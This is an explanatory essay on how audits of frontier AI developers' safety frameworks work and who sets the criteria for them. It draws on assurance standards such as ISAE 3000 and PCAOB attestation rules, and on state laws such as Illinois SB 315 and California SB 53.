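# Who sets the criteria when AI safety frameworks are audited

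## Audits, criteria and AI safety frameworks

In an audit, one party checks another for the benefit of people who cannot check for themselves. The auditor gathers evidence about what a company did, compares it with a set of criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants developed the practice for financial statements and now offer similar services for greenhouse gas figures, information security, anti-bribery procedures and many other subjects.

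Since 2023, some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A few have promised to let outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks. The criteria for such a check come from the framework, which the company being checked wrote itself.

### Who takes part, and what they compare

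Most of the vocabulary comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. Such work involves three parties. The *responsible party* answers for whatever the auditor examines; for AI, this is the developer, the company that builds the model. The *practitioner* is the auditor. The *intended users* are the people the auditor expects to rely on the report, such as regulators, customers or the public, and the audit is meant to raise their confidence. The party that hires the auditor may be the responsible party itself.

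Auditors distinguish between subject matter, criteria and evidence. The subject matter is the thing under examination, the criteria are the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating it, and the evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion.

*Attest Engagements*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an everyday example that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) also uses. Suppose a shop wants to tell the public that its customers are satisfied, and hires an auditor to back the statement. Customer satisfaction is the subject matter, but nobody can observe it directly, so the shop has to choose a measure, or criterion. It could count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, or the repeat purchases made within three months of a first purchase. If it resolved 190 of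 200 complaints and 15 of every 100 new customers came back, the shop would score 95% on the first criterion and 15% on the second. The auditor would also need different evidence for each, since complaints are recorded in complaint files and repeat purchases in sales records.

Under PCAOB's standard, more than one set of criteria may suit the same subject matter, and an auditor could honestly confirm either figure. But the shop may well have known both figures before it chose a measure. A reader told only that an independent auditor confirmed the shop's customer satisfaction cannot tell that the other measure gave a much worse figure.

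According to ICAEW, an internally developed code of conduct can serve as criteria. An auditor can therefore properly assess a company against its own document, such as a safety framework, provided the document passes certain quality tests.

### What a safety framework contains

The main purpose of a safety framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), is to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) at an acceptable level. These are mostly catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

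Most AI safety frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), commits to testing its models for that ability, and states which safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches the threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR, is a typical example. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs tests meant to detect this ability and promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At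 that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Somebody also has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommends removing that power.

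METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks available in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
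| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| Updating the framework | 12 |

All twelve developers provided for changing their frameworks, while four gave no condition under which they would stop developing a model. METR counted statements of intent, which is a low bar, but the pattern still matters to an auditor. Anthropic has amended its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023.

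AI safety frameworks differ in what they measure. OpenAI compares the help a model provides with what was available from the tools of 2021, whereas Google DeepMind considers the harm a model adds to a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level includes meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science or engineering education who wants to make a known weapon. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds in it. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and both companies could truthfully report that they had followed their own frameworks.

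### Where the frameworks came from, and how many there are

METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more companies have joined since. Of the original sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of its survey.

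According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies therefore set their own thresholds.

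The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It seems to have stopped growing at twelve. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve in May 2025, and METR counted twelve in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The most recent count, from September 2026, is also twelve (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

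Zhu also writes that every major developer publishes such a document, which is true of the best-known American companies but not of all major developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among six signatories that had yet to publish a framework. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, since California now requires large developers to publish a framework and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to maintain one.

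### Keeping a promise and making a good one

In a *compliance review*, as Homewood and colleagues define it, an independent outsider assesses whether a company complies with its safety framework. An *adequacy review* examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to mitigate the risks.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons before release, but doesn't specify how hard the tests must be or what result would stop the release. On the afternoon before each launch, the developer asks the model ten easy questions and files the answers. A compliance reviewer would find a dated record for every model and report full compliance, while an adequacy reviewer would report that ten easy questions could not have identified a dangerous model. Both would be right, because the developer did what it promised but the promise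 was too weak. Conversely, a developer with a demanding framework might fail on compliance because it finished one of its many tests three days late, even though its models were safer than the first developer's.

The Seoul commitments already made this distinction by having signatories explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and, as a separate item, "their adherence to that framework". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces this wording and objects that the text does not capture where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient. The post calls these points crucial but concedes that they are hard to evaluate or to write commitments about. That difficulty probably explains some of the appeal of compliance reviews, which don't require the reviewer to judge whether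 the framework is adequate.

The outside checks that developers have promised tend to focus on compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against its own criteria and gave G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 90% for external audit, the highest mark. G42 had promised annual external audits of compliance and outside expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic received 75%. It had promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI, which received 50%, was an exception. It promised outside validation of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, which bear on whether those protections work, but did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

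The words "review" and "audit" don't reliably indicate what kind of work an auditor did, so a reader has to look at the criteria. Homewood and colleagues note that "compliance audit" typically refers to legal obligations and "compliance review" to voluntary standards, yet G42 promises "audits" of a voluntary framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading companies, uses "audit" broadly enough to cover both verification of a developer's own claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards.

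### An independent auditor and independent criteria

People who ask whether an audit was independent are usually asking about the auditor, such as whether the company paid for the audit and could influence the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that AI developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that involves non-public information.

An independent auditor does not guarantee independent criteria. The PCAOB covers the two in separate general standards. One requires the auditor to maintain "honest neutrality" in forming and expressing conclusions. The other allows the company responsible for the subject matter to both develop and select the criteria. An auditor can therefore be completely neutral while applying criteria that its client wrote. In the shop example, a more independent auditor would have made the 95% more trustworthy but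 would not have helped anyone arrive at the 15%.

Existing checks on AI developers differ in whether the checker and the criteria come from outside the company. xAI promises to review its own adherence to its framework regularly, without an independent audit, so both are internal. G42's annual audits would use an outside checker but keep G42's criteria. For the Future of Life Institute's index, both came from outside, as a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators that the institute had selected. However, the panel had limited access. It worked from public material and the companies' answers to a survey, which four of the nine did not submit. A compliance reviewer may see internal records and interview staff, which provides far better evidence, but only about whether the developer meets criteria it set itself.

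*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's law, in which companies design their risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that rules written too early could entrench bad policy. These are good reasons to let a developer write the first draft of its framework. They are weaker reasons to use that draft as the audit criteria, since a developer that writes a demanding framework takes on costs and delays that a developer with an easy one avoids. An auditor who only compares the developer's conduct with its framework can find breaches but has no means of asking for a stronger framework.

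## What assurance standards say about who may choose the criteria

A company may write the criteria for its own audit. The international standard and the American ones both allow this, provided the auditor first judges the criteria suitable and the people who will rely on the report can see them.

ISAE 3000, the international standard, consists of requirements, which bind the auditor, and application paragraphs, which explain the requirements without adding new ones. Most of the text about self-set criteria is in the application paragraphs, whose numbers begin with A. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) reproduces the standard as it stood in July 2022. It lists the substantive changes since 2015, none of which concerns criteria.

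### Before the auditor accepts the work

An auditor must consider the criteria before signing a contract. Paragraph 24 lists the preconditions for an assurance engagement, which the auditor checks after a preliminary look at the job and a discussion with the client. The parties must have suitable roles, and the subject matter must be something an auditor can evaluate consistently. The criteria must be suitable and available to the intended users. The auditor must expect to find enough evidence and must put the conclusion in a written report. The engagement must also have a "rational purpose", meaning a sensible reason for doing it.

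If a precondition is missing, the auditor must raise the problem with the client, who can often fix it, for example by tightening a loosely worded criterion. If the client won't, the auditor must turn the work down unless a law requires them to accept it, in which case the report must not refer to ISAE 3000. Paragraph 41 then requires the auditor to determine during planning whether the criteria are suitable. An auditor who discovers after accepting the work that they are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they stay.

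If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject matter, the auditor may still examine that aspect alone (A36), although the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. An AI developer could use this option to commission an audit that covers how it protects its model weights but not how it tests for dangerous abilities. For audits of this kind, paragraph A44 suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has left out more significant activities with worse results.

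### The five characteristics

Paragraph A45 defines the five characteristics of suitable criteria. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021) illustrates them with cases from company reporting.

| Characteristic | What it requires | How criteria can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps intended users make decisions | A retailer reports a survey of its reputation without disclosing how uncertain the result is |
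| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | A maker of mobile networks leaves a safety investigation into its masts out of its sustainability report |
| Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | A hospital counts patients who received an "appropriate" care package, without defining "appropriate" |
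| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | An employer reports only the survey questions that drew favourable answers |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the information | A report contains so much detail that readers miss the main points |

Suitable criteria need all five characteristics, but the auditor judges how much each one matters in each engagement. Under paragraph A46, "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. Assurance can be either reasonable or limited, with limited being the lower level. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for one are unsuitable for the other, so a client cannot avoid these requirements by paying for limited assurance.

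An auditor can test reliability fairly directly by giving two colleagues the same files and comparing their answers. Relevance, completeness and neutrality are harder to test because they depend on what the intended users need to know. In the mobile network example, the company had properly disclosed the investigation's financial effects in its financial statements, and it wrote its sustainability report mainly for shareholders. The IAASB still considers criteria that let the sustainability report omit the investigation unlikely to be complete, because the matter could clearly affect the company, its suppliers, its customers and people living near the masts.

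Completeness also depends on how broadly the company defines the subject. In another of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer reports what share of the energy used in its own production is green. Its criteria may be complete in the first year, but if it adds its suppliers' energy in the second year, the same criteria are incomplete because they don't define which suppliers count. A company can also make thin criteria complete by narrowing the subject. For example, a shop that counts resolved complaints has a poor measure of customer satisfaction, but the count would be a good measure if the shop reported only on its complaint handling. Similarly, a safety framework may be complete enough for a compliance review but not for an adequacy review.

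### Where criteria come from

Paragraph A48 gives six examples of where criteria may come from: a law, a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, a group without such a process, a scholarly journal or book, a firm that sells them, or someone who designed them for the engagement. A safety framework doesn't fit any of these neatly, since a developer writes it mainly to run its own business. It is probably closest to the internal code of conduct that ICAEW accepts as criteria.

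The source of the criteria affects how much work the auditor has to do. Under paragraph A49, an auditor may presume that criteria from law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same applies to criteria from a recognised expert body, if they are relevant to what the intended users need to know. Auditors call both kinds established criteria. The presumption doesn't cover a company's own criteria, so the auditor has to assess them against the five characteristics.

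The presumption can fail. The hospital in the table used criteria from a health regulator that had followed a transparent process, but the IAASB judges them unsuitable as they stand because they don't define "appropriate" or what counts as a care package, inpatient care or a discharge. Established criteria can also be too general to audit against. ICAEW gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, which a company must first convert into specific objectives for its own systems. Companies therefore do some of the drafting even when an outside body has set the standard.

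The main safeguard against self-serving criteria is paragraph A50, which says that criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce information, or an audit report, that misleads the intended users. The IAASB's guidance treats this as an overarching principle that applies in addition to the five characteristics. Much then depends on how the results are presented. For example, a shop that resolved 95% of complaints can report that figure without misleading anyone, but it would probably mislead users if it called the figure "95% customer satisfaction".

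Under the same paragraph, it is desirable for "the intended users or the engaging party" to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. The engaging party hires the auditor and may also have written the criteria, in which case it would be vouching for its own work. If nobody acknowledges that the criteria are suitable, the auditor may have to assess them differently or provide different information about them in the report.

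Only paragraph A56 directly addresses who chose the criteria, as one of the points an auditor may consider when deciding whether an engagement has a rational purpose. An engagement is more likely to have one if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to. The auditor may also consider how much room for bias there is in applying the criteria, whether the report is likely to circulate beyond its intended users, and whether the client wants to inappropriately attach the auditor's name to something. None of these points is a requirement, so an auditor can accept an engagement in which the users had no say in the criteria.

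### The American rule

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, the source of the customer satisfaction example, states more explicitly that the client or the responsible party selects the criteria, no matter who wrote them. The client also determines whether the criteria are appropriate "for its purposes". ISAE 3000 instead ties suitability to the needs of the intended users, which is a better starting point when those users are the public.

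The PCAOB requires criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. An auditor should ordinarily accept criteria from expert groups that follow due process, including public comment. Criteria from the client or an industry association have to pass the four tests first. The PCAOB doesn't list understandability, but deals with it by restricting who may use the report. For instance, payment terms in a lease may make sense only to the landlord and the tenant. A report that uses those terms as criteria should go only to people who helped to set them or can be expected to understand them.

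The auditor should refuse the work if the criteria are so subjective or vague that competent people could not ordinarily get similar results. The results need not be identical, and forecasts allow a wider range of reasonable answers than past investment returns do. The PCAOB also accepts that auditors will sometimes disagree about whether criteria are precise enough. As in ISAE 3000, criteria too vague for a full examination are also too vague for a review, which provides less assurance.

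AT 101 began as a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body. The Journal of Accountancy explained in 2001 that the auditor is not responsible for selecting the criteria. It later reported that the AICPA had rewritten its standards, using ISAE 3000 as the foundation. Section AT-C 105 now applies to every attestation engagement, the American term for this kind of work. AT-C 205 adds rules for examinations and AT-C 210 for reviews. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, still lists the four American attributes.

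In 2020 the AICPA also began to allow examinations in which the auditor measures the subject matter without the company having to do so first. The company is still responsible for the suitability of the criteria (EY, 2020). According to the MNCPA, a professional society for accountants in Minnesota, the contract must state that the responsible party or the party hiring the auditor selects the criteria. A compliance review in which outsiders evaluate a developer's conduct for themselves would resemble such an examination.

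There is a reasonable case against letting the auditor choose the criteria. An auditor who wrote them would later have to judge whether they were suitable, and the accountants' ethics code treats reviewing one's own work as a threat to objectivity. But whoever chooses them instead doesn't have to be the client.

The AICPA is revising these standards, but the existing sections still apply. In February 2026 it proposed new versions of AT-C 105, 205 and 210 and two new sections on sustainability information. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) reports 23 responses by the 30 June comment deadline. If the AICPA adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

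The revision doesn't appear to reopen the question of who chooses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026) reproduced the AICPA's first 21 questions to commenters in its reply, and none is about who should select the criteria. The nearest issue is how reports are worded. The accounting firm RSM, in its answers to the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), asked for clearer guidance on when a report may say "in accordance with" criteria and when it may say only "based on" them. RSM would keep the first phrase for conduct that complies with criteria the company is expected to follow. Readers of a report on a safety framework would also want to see that phrase.

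### SOC 1, SOC 2 and sustainability reports

Two common American reports show how much the company's role can vary. Both cover firms that run services for other businesses, such as payroll or data hosting, and help customers who cannot inspect the firm's systems themselves.

A SOC 1 report covers a service firm's controls that matter for its customers' financial reporting. The firm's management describes its system and states its own control objectives, for example that only authorised staff can change a salary. Under ISAE 3402, the international counterpart, the auditor examines whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed to meet those objectives. A type two report also covers whether the controls worked in practice. The standard supplies general criteria for a fair description, but the objectives come from the firm. Customers may have some influence over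 them, since ICAEW's examples include objectives agreed between the service firm and its customers.

The AICPA writes the criteria for a SOC 2 report. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as the AICPA set out in a 2016 announcement. The firm designs its own controls, and the auditor evaluates them against these criteria, which the firm can't replace with easier ones. Audits against AI safety frameworks are currently closer to SOC 1, because the developer both states the objectives and designs the safeguards.

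In sustainability reporting, a company may follow a published framework, develop its own criteria or combine the two. ISSA 5000, the IAASB's newer standard for sustainability assurance, permits all three and requires the auditor to evaluate whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB's earlier guidance warns that self-set criteria give management more opportunity for bias, and advises auditors to take particular care over whether such criteria are neutral.

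According to the IAASB, a company's own criteria are more likely to be relevant if they result from a rigorous process with direct input from the intended users and the board. An auditor can also check whether managers use the reported information in their own decisions. If they don't, the company may have chosen that information because it was easy to audit or looked good. The auditor has another reason for suspicion if the company has altered established criteria so that they differ from those common in its sector. If the company is still writing its criteria during the audit, it may have no reasonable basis for what it reports.

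### Why the standards leave the choice to companies

Customers and investors want assurance on subjects that have no established criteria, and ICAEW presents purpose-made criteria as the solution. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), an American group whose members are audit firms, reported growing requests for work beyond financial statements. According to the Journal of Accountancy, demand has risen in sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance on at least part of it. If auditors had to wait for a legislature or an expert body to set criteria in each of these fields, companies that wanted outside assurance could not get it.

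This argument applies well to frontier AI, but it should weaken with time. The IAASB's guidance similarly says that as reporting frameworks mature, a company's departure from common practice is less likely to be appropriate, unless its circumstances have changed or its business is unusual.

### When the client pays and the public reads

To prevent abuse, the standards rely on the auditor to judge whether the criteria are suitable and on disclosure of the criteria to the report's users. Both safeguards are less reliable when the client pays the auditor and the users are the general public.

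An auditor who rejects a client's criteria may lose the fee. ISAE 3000 addresses this through the ethics code, which lists self-interest and intimidation among the threats to an accountant's objectivity and requires the accountant to reduce them to an acceptable level or withdraw. The PCAOB concedes that real independence is "a matter of personal quality" and that rules can guard only against the presumption that it has been lost. Auditors of financial statements have the same conflict of interest, but their clients have to follow accounting standards that somebody else wrote, even if they switch to a friendlier auditor. When a client sets its own criteria, the auditor's decision to accept them is the main check on their quality, so commercial pressure on that decision does more damage.

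An auditor can also defend rejecting a vague criterion more easily than rejecting a lenient one. The auditor can show a client that two people applied the vague criterion and got different answers, but it is much harder to prove that a precise criterion is too easy to meet. The shop's count of resolved complaints is clear and repeatable, so an auditor could object only that it is biased, incomplete or misleading as a measure of satisfaction. Honest auditors may disagree about that, and the client needs only one who accepts the count. The standards are therefore much more reliable at keeping out criteria that nobody can test than criteria that are too easy to meet.

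Disclosure works best for readers who know the subject and can act on what they read. A business that dislikes the control objectives in its payroll provider's SOC 1 report can ask for better ones or change provider. Users can also help to set the criteria in an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the auditor and the named users of the report agree on the criteria, and only those users may rely on the findings. Members of the public have no comparable say over an AI developer's framework. Paragraph A47 of ISAE 3000 warns that criteria suitable for reporting to a regulator may not suit a broader group.

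Readers also see only the company's final criteria. The IAASB notes that companies have no general duty to disclose how they developed their own criteria, though auditors may encourage them to. So even a careful reader of the shop's report might never learn of the 15%.

Disclosure probably achieves more in AI than in many other fields because safety frameworks are public and specialists such as METR read and compare them. A developer with an obviously weak framework can therefore expect criticism. But those specialists can criticise the framework without an audit. A favourable audit report is most likely to mislead people who see the audit firm's name on it and never read the framework.

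None of these protections applies automatically to an AI developer. Competent people who are not accountants may use ISAE 3000, but only an auditor who claims to comply with it has to meet its requirements. A research organisation that uses its own methods to review a developer's conduct need not test the criteria at all. Whoever commissions such a review can write the ISAE 3000 preconditions into the contract and involve some of the intended users in choosing the criteria before the work begins. They can also require the developer to publish which alternative criteria it considered and why it rejected them.

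## What each law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

An auditor can normally presume that criteria set by law are suitable, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois leave the most important choice, how safe a model must be, to the developer. They require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer decides what to promise. The European Union imposes a more general duty to limit risk, though developers still define what level of risk is acceptable. The four steps in the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 don't mention safety frameworks.

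| Regime | Status | Topics it prescribes | Limit on acceptable risk | Penalty for breaching one's own framework | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Ten | Developer decides | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Outside auditor every year; attorney general |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The same ten | Developer decides | Up to $1 million | Attorney general; no audit |
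| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Very similar, "in detail" | Developer decides | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | State office and attorney general; no audit |
| New York S10373 | Bill, introduced May 2026 | As in the RAISE Act | Developer decides | As in the RAISE Act | Would add an outside verifier every year |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 | Four named risks and a process for managing them | Developer decides, but the Commission can object | None as such; fines for breaching the AI Act | European Commission |
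| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on unintended hacking | None | None | Outside auditor or evaluator |

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The main difference is the Illinois audit.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to *IL SB0315* (2026) on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

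The audit applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- defining the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
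- applying safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a threshold
- reviewing test results and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- governing the whole process internally
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models.

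The Act quantifies risk only in its definition of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

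These numbers determine which harms a framework has to deal with, but not how much risk of those harms is acceptable. One developer might accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another only 1 in a million. Both could write a framework that covers all ten topics and pass the audit.

### How a developer's promises enter the audit

Commentators disagree about what the Illinois auditor will examine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the statute, while a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, describes an audit of compliance with the developer's framework. If the audit covers only compliance with the statute, the auditor might confirm that a framework exists and covers the ten topics without checking whether the developer follows it.

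Under Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10. Section 10(a) requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaks its framework also breaks Section 10(a). For example, if a developer promises to test every model before release for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then releases one without the test, the auditor would have to treat the omission as a departure from Section 10, even though no Illinois law requires that particular test.

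Carahsoft's description is therefore correct but incomplete, because the auditor must also cover other requirements in Section 10. That section requires the developer to review its framework every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

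"Compliance with the statute" is too broad a description of what an audit under the Illinois Act covers. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours (Section 15) and the whistleblower protections (Section 20) fall outside the audit unless the developer repeats them in its framework. The drafters may not have intended this, because Section 17 lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the Act only if that rule requires audits that include incident reporting. A developer can avoid a dispute over whether the audit covers incident reporting by including Section 15 in the auditor's contract.

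The auditor thus has two sets of criteria. The presumption of suitability in ISAE 3000 applies to the statutory duties because the legislature wrote them. The developer wrote the framework, and no legislator or regulator had to approve it. Legally requiring the developer to follow the framework doesn't make its commitments any clearer, so an auditor should assess its suitability as carefully as in a voluntary engagement.

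An auditor has more bargaining power than usual if the developer's framework is too vague to audit. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to decline work with unsuitable criteria unless a law obliges them to accept it. SB 315 obliges the developer to hire an auditor but doesn't oblige any auditor to take the job. A developer whose framework is too vague to audit could therefore struggle to find an auditor, and it can be fined for not having one. But it could also keep looking for a less strict one, and SB 315 does not limit the work to auditors who follow ISAE 3000.

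The auditor's report must include a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. The Act does not define good controls, so the auditor will have to find a benchmark for this part of the report. This gives the auditor some room to look beyond the developer's promises. For example, an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch, even if the framework never promised that power.

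The auditor's recommendations are narrower and concern how the developer can improve its "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought a capability threshold was dangerously high could presumably say so, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Which auditing standards apply

SB 315 requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't define this phrase or name a standard. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, not the attestation standards that cover other subjects.

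Read literally, the Act would therefore refer AI auditors to a rulebook for company accounts. The legislature more likely meant that auditors should follow whichever recognised professional standards suit the work. Until a court or an official clarifies the phrase, whoever commissions an audit should name the standard in the contract and have the auditor name it in the report.

No standards exist yet for the kind of audit Illinois requires, but audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to write them.

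The objection is only partly right, because auditors already have general standards for planning their work, gathering evidence and reporting. They lack agreement on the technical questions. A developer might promise "rigorous" testing for biological risks in its framework. An auditor can follow every existing attestation standard and still not know how many experts should have tried to get dangerous instructions out of the model, for how long, or with what tools. If the developer had promised 200 hours of testing by at least five biologists, the auditor could manage quite well with the general standards. The lack of technical standards is therefore a bigger problem when the framework is vague.

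The reply is also weaker than it sounds, because the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for writing the standards. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the Act in a yearly report, but the first isn't due until January 2029. Professional bodies can also be slow. The AICPA's current revision of its attestation standards would apply only from June 2029.

Narrower schemes can move faster. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, welcomes a new joint offering from the AICPA and a company called AIUC. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Auditors of frontier developers could probably use some of its methods, but testing a company's AI agents differs from deciding whether a developer properly tested its models for the ability to help with biological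 weapons.

If nobody has written technical standards by 2028, the first auditors, chosen by the developers, will have to use their own methods. Later auditors may well treat those methods as the "best practices" in the Act.

### Who may audit, and what happens after a breach

An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists, and a technical organisation could qualify by showing that it knows how to conduct an audit. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor.

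Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client, but they don't clearly exclude one that helped design the safeguards under review or hopes to sell the developer other services. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in the report, which helps, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can switch to another the next year.

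The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a stolen file about a model's weaknesses could do real damage. However, auditors normally keep records that let another auditor check how they reached their conclusion. Before the work begins, the two sides should agree on how to keep these records.

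Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The two state bodies may see the report on request, but only "with redactions". The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and must decide how many lapses that allows. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

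Section 25 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to have an audit, makes a prohibited false statement or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue. Because every company subject to the audit has revenue above $500 million, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

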